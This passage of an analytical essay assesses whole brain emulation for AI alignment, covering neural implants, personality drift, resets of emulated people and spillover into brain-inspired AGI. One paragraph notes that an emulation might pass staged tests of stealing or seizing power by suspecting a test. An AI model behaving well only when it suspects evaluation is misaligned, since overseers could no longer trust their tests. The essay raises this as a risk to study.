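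Other wireless implants can do more but are larger. *Wireless agents for brain recording and stimulation modalities* (2023) describes "neurograins", chips 650 micrometres wide and 250 micrometres thick that run on radio power and can both record and stimulate. StimDust, an ultrasound-powered stimulator with a volume of 1.7 cubic millimetres, worked through more than 5 centimetres of pig tissue, according to *Implantable Pulse Generators for Deep Brain Stimulation*. It was tested in live rats on the sciatic nerve.

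The smallest device known to transmit brain activity wirelessly is the MOTE, from Cornell University. Medical Design Briefs gives its size as about 300 by 70 micrometres and reports that it worked in a living animal for more than a year. This shows that a very small chip can keep transmitting from inside the brain. But if the MOTE is as thick as it is wide, it has about 1.5 million times the volume of a nanobot one micrometre across.

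Some of the most recent work aims to keep the chips out of the tissue. *A method for efficient, rapid, and minimally invasive implantation* (2026) points out that implanting batches of chips directly in the brain can damage or displace large numbers of neurons. It describes dummy chips 240 micrometres wide that rest on the surface of a rat's cortex, each with a carbon fibre 7 to 8 micrometres thick that reaches a millimetre down. Of 214 insertions, 187 succeeded. This seems a sensible design for a brain implant, but it loses the advantage neural dust had for scanning, where the sensors could in principle be anywhere.

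### Electronics carried by immune cells

Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a way to deliver working electronics through the bloodstream. *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation* (Yadav, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes discs 10 micrometres wide and about 200 nanometres thick. Each is in effect a solar cell, with a light-absorbing polymer between two electrodes. The team chemically attached the discs to monocytes, white blood cells that can cross the blood-brain barrier and move towards inflamed tissue.

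The researchers first tested the hybrids in a laboratory chamber that imitates the wall of a blood vessel. The hybrids crossed it about 12 times faster than discs without cells, though about a third as fast as monocytes without discs. About 87 percent of the hybrids stayed intact.

In mice, the team injected a bacterial toxin into part of the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, to inflame it. They then injected 2 million hybrids into a vein. Three days later they measured the amount of titanium, one of the materials in the discs, in the brain and estimated that about 14,000 discs had arrived, or 0.7 percent of the dose. The number was negligible when they injected discs without cells, or when they injected salt solution into the thalamus instead of the toxin.

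Once in place, the discs could activate neurons. Researchers shone near-infrared light through the mice's heads for 20 minutes, then counted cells containing c-Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active. They found about 318 such cells per square millimetre in the target area, compared with 108 in mice that had the discs but received no light. The light reached beyond the target area, but the extra activity faded within a few tens of micrometres of its edge. In a separate test with ordinary electrodes, 14 of 64 neurons fired more when the light came on.

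These controls are strong evidence that the discs themselves stimulated the neurons. However, the delivery method depends on inflammation, which is a serious drawback for scanning. A donor's healthy brain would have no inflammation to attract the monocytes, and inflaming the whole brain would be dangerous and could alter the synapses the scan is meant to record. Yadav's team suggests that other cell types could carry devices to other targets, but a scan needs a carrier that reaches every part of the brain.

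The delivery rate is also low. If 0.7 percent of hybrids reached a human brain, delivering one disc per neuron would take about 12 trillion hybrids, several thousand times the number of monocytes in an adult's blood. Repeated injections and better carriers would help, and Yadav and colleagues list ways to increase the rate, including modifying the cells and changing the injection site.

Power would be another problem in people. When fairly bright light shone through a whole mouse brain and skull, about 6.5 millimetres of tissue, each disc produced about half a nanowatt. This would just about supply the hypothetical energy needed to report one neuron's activity 200 times a second. But the discs convert only 0.18 percent of the light that reaches them into electricity, which the team says is a record for devices of this kind. To supply 17 watts to a network with one device per neuron, more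 than 9,000 watts of light would have to reach the discs, and nearly all of it would turn into heat.

News coverage has exaggerated how capable and how small the discs are. New Atlas reported that they "power themselves", although they need a laser outside the head. Yadav's team describes the implantation as autonomous, but the monocytes do the navigating. MIT News gives the discs' size as "one-billionth the length of a grain of rice", which would make them smaller than an atom. Their volume is about a billionth of that of a grain of rice.

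### Spread, clearance and long-term safety

A scan would need devices that stay in place while they measure and can then leave. Yadav and colleagues found that the fluorescent signal from their hybrids returned to normal within 10 days of injection. When they injected discs without cells directly into the brain, the discs didn't spread or fall in number over six months. The carrier therefore seems to affect how long a disc stays. The team suggests linkers that would release a disc from its cell after delivery, which might keep it in place for longer, and materials that would break down after use. No one has yet tested either in these devices.

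Kim's magnetoelectric discs spread about 500 micrometres from the injection site, and microscope images suggested that some cells had taken them in. The discs still worked after three months, when 60 percent of trials produced a response, down from 68 percent at four weeks. Such gradual changes may not matter much for a treatment, but a scanning device that drifted half a millimetre would end up among different neurons, and one inside a cell could no longer touch the outside of a synapse.

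Both teams checked for an immune reaction in the brain by measuring proteins that increase when glial cells respond to injury. They found little difference between injecting the devices and injecting salt solution. In Kim's study, steel wires 300 micrometres thick caused a much stronger reaction than the discs. Yadav's team also found no harmful changes in blood tests, movement, memory for objects or the condition of the main organs.

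These results are encouraging, but they come from small doses in a few animals. The behavioural tests used eight mice per group, and only two mice contributed to the six-month results. A side effect that occurs in 30 percent of mice would have about a 6 percent chance of not appearing in any of the eight. The dose also matters, since repeated stimulation in Kim's cell cultures harmed neurons at a disc density of 1 microgram per square millimetre but not at 0.75. Other magnetoelectric materials may have different risks, and *Crosstalk-free optical indicator-actuator combinations for bidirectional optogenetics* (2026) still lists biocompatibility as a concern. It describes an alternative that embeds magnetic discs in flexible nanofibres, which researchers have tried in mice and in human brain tissue outside the body. That approach needs larger samples and long-term tests.

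No one has shown that the cell-carried discs are safe in people. The NIH Common Fund, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, says they could lead to new treatments if they prove safe and effective. A patient with a brain tumour might reasonably accept risks from such a treatment, but a healthy person would have less reason to accept them for a scan, especially one that put billions of devices into the brain rather than thousands.

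### From stimulating neurons to mapping synapses

The table compares the devices with what a scanning nanobot would have to do. The number of discs in Kim's experiment is estimated from their mass.

| Device | Size | Number or location | What it does | Power source | Reports from a known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetoelectric discs (Kim and colleagues) | 0.25 by 0.05 micrometres | About 170 million in one region of a mouse brain | Stimulates | Magnetic field | No |
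| Cell-carried discs (Yadav and colleagues) | 10 by 0.2 micrometres | About 14,000 in a mouse brain | Stimulates | Near-infrared light | No |
| Early neural dust | 800 micrometres | On a nerve or muscle in rats | Records | Ultrasound | Yes, from where a surgeon attached it |
| MOTE | 300 by 70 micrometres | In the brain of a living animal | Records | Light | Yes, from where researchers implanted it |
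| Scanning nanobot | About 1 micrometre or less | At least 86 billion, throughout a human brain | Measures wiring, molecules and activity | Any that doesn't overheat the brain | Yes, to within about a micrometre |

The devices small enough to deliver in large numbers only stimulate neurons, and those that record their activity are hundreds of micrometres long. Stimulation is easier because the device only has to turn incoming energy into a voltage. A recording device has to detect a weak signal, distinguish it from noise and send it out of the head in a form that identifies where it came from.

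Magnetoelectric particles might eventually do this without circuits, because the effect also works in reverse. The electric field from a firing neuron should slightly change a particle's magnetisation, which a scanner outside the head might detect. So far this method has been explored only in theory and simulations. One calculation that Bonato and colleagues cite puts the change at 1,000 gauss for a particle touching the neuron's membrane and 1 gauss for one that isn't. Another gives a range from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³ amperes per metre. When converted to the same units, the largest values from the two calculations differ by a factor of tens of millions, so they are a poor guide to whether the method would work.

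Finding the devices is also a problem. Yadav's team located their discs by killing the mice and slicing their brains. Kim's team could see the discs on MRI scans, but only as a single patch. That is enough for stimulating a region, which doesn't require knowing which disc is next to which neuron.

To use stimulation for mapping, as Randi's team did in worms, researchers would need to control each device separately. Yadav's team took a step towards this by making two versions of their disc that respond to different colours of light, which they tested through a slice of brain half a millimetre thick. Two colours can control only two groups of discs. Even if researchers could stimulate every neuron separately, the method would show which neurons affect each other but would not measure the receptors at the synapses between them.

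## Whether an emulated person would stay the same

Suppose a scan succeeds and the donor's friends recognise the emulation at once. If it is to help with AI alignment, its values also have to last for the years that the work might take. Personality drift is a change in an emulation's character or values away from those of the person scanned. It could happen in four ways:

- The copy is wrong from the start because the scan or the model left something out.
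- The copy starts out right, but its update rules are wrong, so ordinary experience gradually turns it into someone else.
- Everything works, and the emulation changes as any person might over a long and perhaps lonely life.
- Someone edits the emulation, or its owners copy some versions more than others.

Some drift would matter only for personal identity. An emulation that forgot its childhood would have lost part of the donor without becoming more dangerous, but one that stopped caring about other people would be a safety problem even if its memory were intact. Relatives of real patients also seem to give moral change more weight than memory loss when they judge identity. Strohminger and Nichols, in *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), questioned 248 family members of people with degenerative brain diseases. Changes in a patient's moral character made relatives feel the patient had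 become someone else, while memory loss had no measurable effect.

Severe errors may be less dangerous than subtle ones. The 2026 LessWrong memo warns that uploading might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane", but the operators would notice this quickly and could stop the program. They would have more trouble with an emulation that worked well and had slightly different aims.

### What drugs, genes and lost sleep do to people

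The memo's author thinks the update rules are the part most likely to go wrong. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that fast signalling tolerates damage. Learning and mood depend on molecular machinery inside cells, and the author argues that small changes to this machinery alter how people learn and behave. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore resemble someone on long-term medication, who is recognisably the same person but has different emotions and habits.

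The contrast with fast signalling is too simple, since damage to the frontal lobes can change someone's character and leave their speech intact. The memo's examples vary in quality, and the best is SSRIs, common antidepressants that slow the removal of serotonin from synapses. *Personality Change During Depression Treatment* (Tang et al., 2009) describes a trial in which 240 people with depression received the SSRI paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. Among patients whose depression had improved equally, those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress) as those on the placebo, and 3.5 times as much change in extraversion. The drug seems to have changed personality scores more than its effect on depression would explain.

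But an SSRI is a large disturbance by molecular standards. Meyer and colleagues (2004) found with brain scans that ordinary doses occupy about 80 percent of the proteins that remove serotonin. An emulation with an error that large would be a poor model of the serotonin system. The drug trials are weaker evidence about small errors.

The memo's example of a small molecular change is a common variant in the gene for COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. One version of the enzyme is roughly a third less active than the other, and early studies linked the less active version to better performance on tests of mental flexibility. Barnett, Scoriels and Munafò (2008) pooled the published results and found a difference in IQ of about one point, with no reliable effect on most of the other tests. The evidence for the memo's claim that the variant "measurably affects cognitive style" is therefore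 weak.

This result supports Eth's argument that brains tolerate small disturbances. People seem to manage almost equally well with either version of the enzyme. However, they have had their version since conception, so their brains may have adjusted to it as they grew. An emulation would acquire all its errors at once, in an adult brain.

The evidence on sleep is mixed too. According to the memo, losing sleep "profoundly" impairs consolidation, the process that stabilises new memories. Newbury and colleagues (2021) pooled experiments on sleep deprivation and found that staying awake before learning reduced later memory by about 0.62 standard deviations. Staying awake after learning, when consolidation should happen, reduced it by only 0.28. One lost night has a modest effect, but nobody has measured the effect over years, which is what would matter if developers failed to reproduce whatever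 sleep does to synapses.

### Dopamine drugs and changed desires

A more worrying case comes from Parkinson's disease, in which neurons that produce dopamine die. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors directly. In *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2010), Weintraub and colleagues assessed 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and binge eating. They found at least one in 17.1 percent of patients taking an agonist and 6.9 percent of the others.

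That survey assessed each patient only once, but Corvol and colleagues followed 411 patients over time in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (2018). Among patients with no such disorder at the start, an estimated 52 percent of those who had ever taken an agonist developed a disorder within five years, compared with 12 percent of those who had never taken one. The symptoms gradually faded in patients who stopped the drug.

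These patients can keep their memories, language and intelligence while their desires change. Dopamine helps the brain learn which actions are worth repeating, so a fault in how an emulation simulated it could change the emulated person's desires in a similar way. A test on the first day would be too early to reveal the problem.

The comparison is imperfect because Parkinson's has already damaged these patients' dopamine systems, and the drugs stimulate receptors in a way that natural signals don't. Many patients never develop a disorder, but if the donor chosen for emulation was susceptible, every copy would be too. Unlike doctors, the operators could correct the faulty number in the software once they had found it.

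### Small errors that grow

Brains tolerate disturbances partly because they compensate for them. When a neuron receives too little input, for instance, its synapses tend to strengthen over the following hours or days until its firing recovers. This compensation is itself an update rule, and if developers got that rule wrong, the emulation would lose some of the tolerance that Eth relies on.

A simple calculation shows why this matters over long runs. Suppose strengthening and weakening balance out in some group of real synapses, but in the emulation strengthening wins by 0.1 percent a day. After a week the synapses are 0.7 percent too strong, which no test of behaviour would detect. After ten subjective years, they are

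1.001³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 38 times too strong.

A working compensation rule would stop this early on. Without one, the emulation would probably become incoherent eventually, but it might be capable and odd for a long time first.

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an online survey of ways to make people much more intelligent, rates the potential for altered values much higher for emulation than for the other methods it considers, such as gene editing. One reason is that structures beneath the cortex have a lot to do with values and are more varied than the cortex, so they would take more work to model accurately. Another is that developers would copy what they could and fill in the rest by trial and error.

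The second reason adds to the worry that a company could have a profitable emulation before a safe one. Developers would keep adjusting the emulation until it did good work, but would face no comparable pressure to correct an error in how much it cared about other people.

### How much people change anyway

Even a perfect emulation would change as it gained experience. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age*, pooled 152 studies that had tested the same people more than once. They measured how well people kept their rank on a trait, with 1 meaning no change. Over about seven years, the correlation was 0.31 in childhood and 0.64 at age 30, then levelled off at about 0.74 between 50 and 70. Some of the shortfall from 1 is measurement error.

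Changes can still accumulate over a lifetime. In *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (2019), Damian and colleagues compared 1,795 Americans' answers to a personality questionnaire with the answers they had given 50 years earlier, in high school. The average correlation was only 0.31, even after correction for measurement error. Traits shifted by an average of half a standard deviation, mostly toward what psychologists call maturity, which includes becoming calmer and more conscientious.

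These results are a reason to choose middle-aged donors, whose characters have mostly settled. Hanson also expects higher market demand for them, since *The Age of Em* puts most emulations near a peak of productivity at a subjective age of 50 or more. The results also suggest that ordinary ageing is the least worrying kind of drift, at least over periods that people have lived through.

An emulation could live through far more time than those periods cover. Over two calendar years, one running at 5 times human speed would live through ten subjective years, which is within normal experience. At 1,000 times, far beyond the memo's estimate for current hardware, it would live through 2,000. It would pass the longest human life on record, Jeanne Calment's 122 years, in about 45 calendar days. Extending Damian's half a standard deviation per 50 years to 2,000 years gives a change of 20 standard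 deviations, but that number has no psychological meaning because nobody has data on minds that old.

In *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, from the digital economy research group MIT IDE, Hanson guesses that an emulation would be useful for perhaps a subjective century and would then retire to a slower speed. A 2,000-year research programme would therefore need a succession of minds, each of which would have to learn the work from the last.

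Speed would also isolate an emulation from ordinary people. If a friend took a minute to reply, the wait would feel like five minutes to an emulation running at 5 times human speed, and almost 17 hours to one running at 1,000 times. An emulation could have other emulations for company, but by the memo's figures each companion would need another 20,000 chips.

The closest case that has been measured may be a simulated flight to Mars, in which six men lived in a sealed habitat for 520 days. Basner and colleagues, in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars* (2014), found that two showed no disturbance or distress. One of the others reported symptoms of depression in 93 percent of the weeks, and another developed lasting insomnia. Six volunteers are too few for a reliable estimate, and these six were carefully chosen and had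 each other's company, a schedule and a known release date. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 520 days in about half a calendar day.

### Editing and selection

Deliberate changes would probably be faster than any of these. Eth accepts that each modification would carry some risk of changing an emulation's values, but expects emulations to be careful. Such care is a reasonable safeguard against large changes with predictable effects, but it can't help against faulty update rules, which the emulation never chooses.

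It is also weaker against a series of small upgrades. Suppose each of 100 upgrades shifts a trait by 0.05 standard deviations, too little to look alarming. The shifts would typically add up to half a standard deviation if their directions were random, but to five standard deviations if they all went the same way. Earlier upgrades would also have slightly changed the mind that approves each new one. An emulation could guard against this by comparing each new version with the original instead of the previous one. It could also start a saved copy of its original self and ask the copy for an opinion.

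Owners might want changes that the emulation didn't want. The memo discusses distillation, in which developers train a cheaper neural network to imitate an emulation. Its author guesses that the network might reproduce the next few seconds of behaviour, but is much less confident that it would reproduce how someone's beliefs develop over months or years. At $40,000 an hour for the full emulation, an owner would be tempted to use the cheaper version anyway. Shulman fears more generally that competition could force everyone to adopt an alteration that made emulations more productive, even if it also made them more likely to go insane or change their values.

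A population of emulations can change even if no individual does. Suppose one copy in a million is slightly more ruthless about work, and this version multiplies 1 percent a day faster than everyone else. It would make up half the population after about 3.8 years. Psychiatric tests might find nothing wrong with any single copy, and Eth's point about unwanted self-modification would not apply, because nobody would have modified themselves.

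### Comparing a copy with a dead donor

The psychiatric screening that Eth counts on would help with familiar conditions such as depression or psychosis, but it might miss new ones. Doctors had prescribed dopamine agonists for Parkinson's since the 1970s, but they widely recognised the link with gambling only in the 2000s. Patients often hide these problems or don't regard them as problems, so doctors also question relatives. If an emulation had a new kind of fault, screeners might have no previous cases to compare it with and nobody to question who had lived alongside the emulation.

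After a destructive scan, researchers could compare the emulation only with records they had made of the donor beforehand. They would also need to know how much the donor's own answers varied. Suppose a donor answers 1,000 questions about moral choices and personal preferences twice, a month apart, and gives the same answer 85 percent of the time. An emulation that matches the donor 84 percent of the time is about as consistent as the donor was. If it matches only 70 percent of the time, something has probably gone wrong.

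This could catch errors in the initial copy, but it becomes less useful with time. After ten subjective years, some of the emulation's answers ought to have changed, and nobody can know which answers the donor would have changed in that time. Saved copies can show how much the emulation has changed since its first day, but a real person would have changed too.

Researchers could test the update rules on groups of animals by emulating some mice and comparing how they learn and age with how their living littermates do. No mouse could be in both groups, but the two groups should change in similar ways if the rules are right. However, mice can't be tested for honesty or for how they would handle political power.

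The only direct way to test whether an emulated person would stay the same over a long run is to run the emulation for that long. By the memo's figures, ten subjective years at 5 times human speed would take two calendar years and cost about $700 million. The emulation could do useful research meanwhile, but its operators would have reason to check its work especially carefully until the run ended.

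Another weakness of staged tests, such as giving the emulation a chance to steal or seize power, is that it might behave well because it suspects a test. The donor would have agreed to join the project, so the emulation would remember that tests were likely.

### Saved copies, short runs and several donors

The most obvious remedy is to reboot the emulation from a saved copy, as Salamon described. Shulman suggests scheduling these reboots. His emulations would undergo thorough psychological testing, work for a limited time and then consent to deletion, so that fresh copies of the tested version could replace them before their values diverged. Ten subjective years of work would be split into 520 week-long runs.

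This would prevent most slow drift, but it would also prevent the emulation from learning. Each new copy would have to catch up by reading notes. At 250 words a minute, a copy that ran for only an hour would spend all of it reading once the notes reached 15,000 words. A copy with 40 working hours would reach the same limit at 600,000 words. Summaries would help, though much expertise is hard to write down. The notes could also carry changed opinions from one copy to the next.

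For longer jobs, Shulman proposes saving a new version of the emulation after it has learned what it needs. That version would include any other changes too, so the operators would have to test it again. A longer run would allow more useful learning but increase the risk of drift, and nobody yet knows how quickly an emulation would drift.

Emulating several donors would offer a different kind of protection, because the emulations could check one another. Eth suggests choosing donors from diverse cultures. A well-coordinated group might then approach what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together.

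Suppose five emulations decide by majority vote, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of drifting badly. The chance that at least three drift badly is about 0.9 percent. But if all five run on the same faulty update rules, their errors won't be independent, and the risk could be close to 10 percent.

| Source of drift | Going back to a saved copy | Short runs from one tested version | Several donors |
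|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the original copy | No help, since the saved copy has the same error | No help | Helps if the errors differ |
| Wrong update rules | Helps if someone notices in time | Helps if the effects take longer than one run | Little help if all use the same rules |
| Ordinary change | Helps if someone notices in time | Helps, at the cost of learning | Helps if they change in different ways |
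| Editing and selection | Helps if the owners want to go back | Helps if the version stays fixed | Little help if all face the same pressures |

An initial error is the hardest to fix after the fact, which makes the scan and the tests on the first day especially important.

### Whether resetting people wrongs them

Shulman's proposal involves deleting a very large number of emulated people. On one view he mentions, this is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out, because a nearly identical copy carries on. He also cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman notes that the question was only about a person's future self, not about whether someone survives through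 a copy made before the events they are about to forget.

Losing an hour to a reset may be like forgetting a night out, but losing ten years would mean losing friendships and perhaps convictions. Short runs reduce the loss at each reset but not the total, since replacing a copy every week for ten subjective years would still erase ten years of someone's experience. Short runs are kinder only if one long loss is worse than many short ones with the same total.

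Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think this kind of treatment could be seriously wrong. Their main example is Emma, a fictional emulation built by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her developers repeatedly erase her memories, deceive her about where she is, test her with bereavement and betrayal, and delete the versions they don't like. The paper lists ten ways this may wrong her, including destruction, brainwashing and confinement.

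The developers can't easily claim self-defence, because they created the danger. Doubt about whether software can be conscious isn't enough to excuse them either. Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1 percent chance that Emma has interests comparable to a person's would mean her treatment needed justifying.

Emma's case is harsher than that of a copy of one donor would be, because she spends millions of subjective years in confused states before she can think clearly. An accurate copy would skip that stage. A donor could also read about the resets and accept them before the scan, whereas Emma can't agree in advance to the process that gives her the ability to agree. Some donors might accept the resets for the same reasons that other people volunteer for dangerous jobs.

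That answers only part of the objection. Consent should be informed, but some of the tests depend on deception. A donor could agree in general to being deceived, as people in some psychology experiments do, without knowing about each test. The emulation might also change its mind after experiencing what the donor had only imagined.

Resetting makes this last problem worse. If a copy objects on the third day of its run, the reset erases the objection. The next copy starts from a point when the donor was still willing, so it will probably agree again. The operators could collect hundreds of agreements this way from someone who regretted agreeing every time. To avoid this, they would have to record every objection and show the record to each new copy before asking it to agree.

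Another option is to store each copy at the end of its run instead of deleting it. At the cloud prices quoted in the memo, storing one emulation's 3 to 5 petabytes would cost $60,000 to $100,000 a month, about as much as running it for two hours. Storing all 520 weekly copies in full would cost $31 million to $52 million a month, more than running one emulation continuously. Saving only the differences between copies might be much cheaper. Bradley and Saad are doubtful about backups. They point out that saving more copies may only multiply the number of people wrongfully created, and they ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroyed the copies.

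## Whether emulation research would hasten other kinds of AGI

Even an unfinished emulation project could affect the risk from AI, whereas drift and resets become a problem only if someone finishes an emulation. While working out how to copy a brain, researchers might learn enough about how brains think for someone else to build brain-inspired AGI. Such a system would fall into the dip in Eth's J-shaped curve, with a brain's messiness but no particular person's values. According to Eth, Bostrom thinks this risk might make it better to promote AGI built from scratch, even if emulation would be safer.

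In her talk, Salamon listed the three main inputs emulation needs: hardware, brain imaging, and computational neuroscience to interpret the images. All three also speed up brain-like AI. She didn't know whether they would speed up emulation or brain-like AI more, and said she was least certain about whether emulation could come first.

Some of these inputs help emulation more than others. Brain-inspired AGI doesn't require a synapse-by-synapse scan of a brain, so better microscopes mostly help emulation. Faster hardware helps every kind of AGI, though emulation needs more of it because it has to simulate details that a designer could leave out. Computational neuroscience overlaps most, since emulation and brain-inspired AGI both depend on understanding how neurons process information and learn. Unfortunately, Salamon also expected this to be the bottleneck and thought extra funding could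 help.

### Partial emulations

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an article posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, turns this worry into a case against the field. Its author thinks a finished emulation would be very good for humanity. The objection is to partial emulations, which reproduce some of what makes the human brain powerful without reproducing a person. Even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count. The argument has four main premises:

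1. Progress will be gradual. Some parts of the brain are easier to measure and model than others, so researchers will be able to emulate some of them long before they can emulate all of them.
2. Ability is easier to copy than character. Developers can train a partial model to be useful well before they know how to make it human.
3. AI developers will get hold of partial emulations, or of the methods for making them, and are well equipped to exploit them.
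4. Faster progress in AI makes human extinction more likely.

The author concludes that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would be harmful, and that a project is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

The field's plans support the first premise. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and small fish, could arrive within the decade. Researchers would use them to answer basic questions before moving on to mammals. The article's author worries more about the mammal emulations, because while a project worked up from a mouse to a human, someone else could take the mouse model, enlarge its cortex and train the result as an AI. Nobody knows whether that would produce anything useful.

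The second premise becomes more plausible if developers use machine learning to fill gaps in their measurements, since training a model to be useful is easier than training it to be like a particular person. The author imagines an emulation that behaves just like a human for 30 seconds, then slowly diverges as its inhuman learning rules take effect.

A project could try to avoid these dangers by working in secret, but the author doubts that secrecy would last for the many years required. It could also try to copy the brain without understanding it, but it would still need small test models, and anyone able to copy a whole cortex could copy a piece of one. Or it could leave out the update rules, so that the emulation wouldn't reveal how the brain learns. The author thinks such a frozen emulation would be about as useful as a language model, which people already have.

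One commenter on the article objected to the third premise, arguing that AI companies have no trouble making progress without neuroscience. The author replied that emulations are supposed to rescue humanity by doing something those companies' systems can't, such as rapidly improving their own intelligence. If so, the project would put that ability into a computer some time before it had a trustworthy person to use it.

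This reply works well against plans in which emulations outthink every AI, but less well if the point of emulating people is that others can trust them. An emulated alignment researcher who is no cleverer than the donor might be worth having even if they had little to teach an AI company. The spillover is therefore most worrying when the plan calls for exceptionally capable emulations.

The author also allows some exceptions. Mapping the brain's wiring might be safe if researchers don't try to work out how the brain learns. A frozen emulation might be both easy and useful, or partial emulations might be harder to exploit than expected. If a company has already discovered the brain's main algorithms but hasn't yet turned them into AGI, an emulation project would reveal little new and might be worth racing to finish first.

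The author names the start-up Flourish as one that might do this. Flourish has raised $500 million from investors including Jeff Bezos and Alphabet's venture arm, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). It plans to use its own neuroscience laboratory to find ways to build AI that needs less than a tenth of the power, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Flourish is evidence that AI developers would use discoveries from emulation research. But it also makes that research less important, because a well-funded company is already looking for the same algorithms.

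### Mapping the brain's drives

In the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Steven Byrnes agrees that a typical emulation project would probably do more harm than good. He makes an exception for some kinds of connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, which he defended in his 2023 essay.

Byrnes distinguishes brain regions that run large learning algorithms, such as the cortex and cerebellum, from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain the circuits for innate drives, including social instincts. If researchers worked out the learning algorithms first, people could build AGI without knowing how to give it anything like compassion. Byrnes would prefer researchers to understand the drives first, ideally long before the learning algorithms.

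Byrnes expects wiring maps to help with this. A map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned, like the trained parameters of an AI model, and contains only indirect evidence about how it learned. The cortex is also fairly uniform, and researchers have already published thousands of small studies of its circuits. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons with different jobs, such as tracking loneliness. Byrnes says that researchers carefully characterise only about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 2,000 groups would take 200 years, so a map showing which to study first would be valuable.

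The difficulty of reading update rules from a brain scan supports Byrnes's case, but an emulation needs those rules. On his argument, wiring maps are safe partly because they leave the rules out, so a project that went on to discover them would lose this protection. Byrnes does think that having human maps ready early would help emulation, because once people understood the brain well enough to build brain-inspired AGI, they might be able to build an emulation soon afterwards. He also gives reasons why it could take years longer, such as a need for data that the maps don't include.

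The article's author replies that publishing a whole connectome would probably make partial emulations much easier to build, and doubts that anyone can solve alignment without studying how intelligence works. Byrnes thinks that choosing an AI's goals is largely separate from making it good at achieving them, so progress on the first problem needn't bring AGI closer. They disagree partly about how much delay to AGI they would give up for progress on alignment.

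In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose a government program based on similar reasoning. They ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the brains of five animals: a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. These species have very different social lives. Prairie voles are monogamous, tree shrews are territorial and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. Researchers would compare the animals' reward circuits and use what they learned to design better reward signals for AI. Marblestone and Payne argue that current training shapes an AI's outward behavior but seems to leave its hidden goals untouched.

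The budget comes to $30 million a brain, less than a third of the $100 million Schons gives for mapping a mouse brain. Both authors also have a professional interest in the plan. Payne leads E11 Bio, and Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which sets up organisations of the kind they propose.

One brain per species may also be too few. If wiring varies between individual mammals even a fraction as much as it does between worms, researchers couldn't tell from a single vole brain which of its differences from a mouse brain have to do with monogamy.

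Marblestone and Payne count some spillover as a benefit. They would publish all the maps, and they expect the programme to help designers of brain-inspired chips and train students in "brain-inspired AI engineering". Publishing the cortex's wiring would do little harm if Byrnes is right about the cortex, but nobody could withdraw the data if he turned out to be wrong.

### Eth's two races

Eth argues for speeding up a different technology, the nanoscale probes he thinks emulation needs to study living neurons. Brain-inspired AGI could probably do without them, because its designers can invent substitutes for whatever they don't understand. Better probes would therefore help emulation more than brain-inspired AGI. However, they would also help brain-inspired AGI catch up with AGI built from scratch, which is a problem if brain-inspired AGI is the least safe kind.

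Eth argues that emulation and brain-inspired AGI depend on similar technology and would probably arrive close together, so a few years' advantage could easily change which came first. AGI built from scratch depends on different research and is more likely to arrive much earlier or much later than emulation, so the same advantage would seldom change the order.

A simple model can test this. Suppose better probes give emulation a two-year gain on brain-inspired AGI, and brain-inspired AGI a two-year gain on AGI built from scratch. Without the probes, emulation is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before brain-inspired AGI to eight years after it. AGI built from scratch is equally likely to arrive at any time in a 40-year window, and the two gaps are independent. If that window runs from 10 years before brain-inspired AGI to 30 years after it, the chance that brain-inspired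 AGI comes first is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent without the probes and 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent with them. The other rows use different windows, and the last also puts emulation further behind.

| When AGI built from scratch arrives, relative to brain-inspired AGI | Brain-inspired AGI first, without → with probes | Emulation first, without → with probes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years before to 30 years after | 60% → 48% | 15.5% → 34% |
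| 20 years before to 20 years after | 40% → 33% | 10.5% → 24% |
| 36 years before to 4 years after | 8% → 9% | 2.5% → 8% |
| 20 years before to 20 years after, with emulation 2 to 12 years behind brain-inspired AGI | 50% → 55% | 0% → 0% |

Eth's argument holds in the first two rows. In the third, AGI built from scratch has such a large lead that the probes slightly raise the chance of getting brain-inspired AGI first, although they help emulation more. The last row is worse for his argument, because emulation is too far behind to come first and the probes only help brain-inspired AGI.

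There is good reason to expect something like the last row, because an emulation has to get almost everything about the brain right, while designers of brain-inspired AGI can borrow whatever works and invent the rest. Eth supports speeding up emulation only if this doesn't make brain-inspired AGI more likely to come first. His case for probes therefore depends on emulation being a close competitor, and he gives little evidence for this beyond the technology the two have in common.

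### How much AI would gain from emulation research

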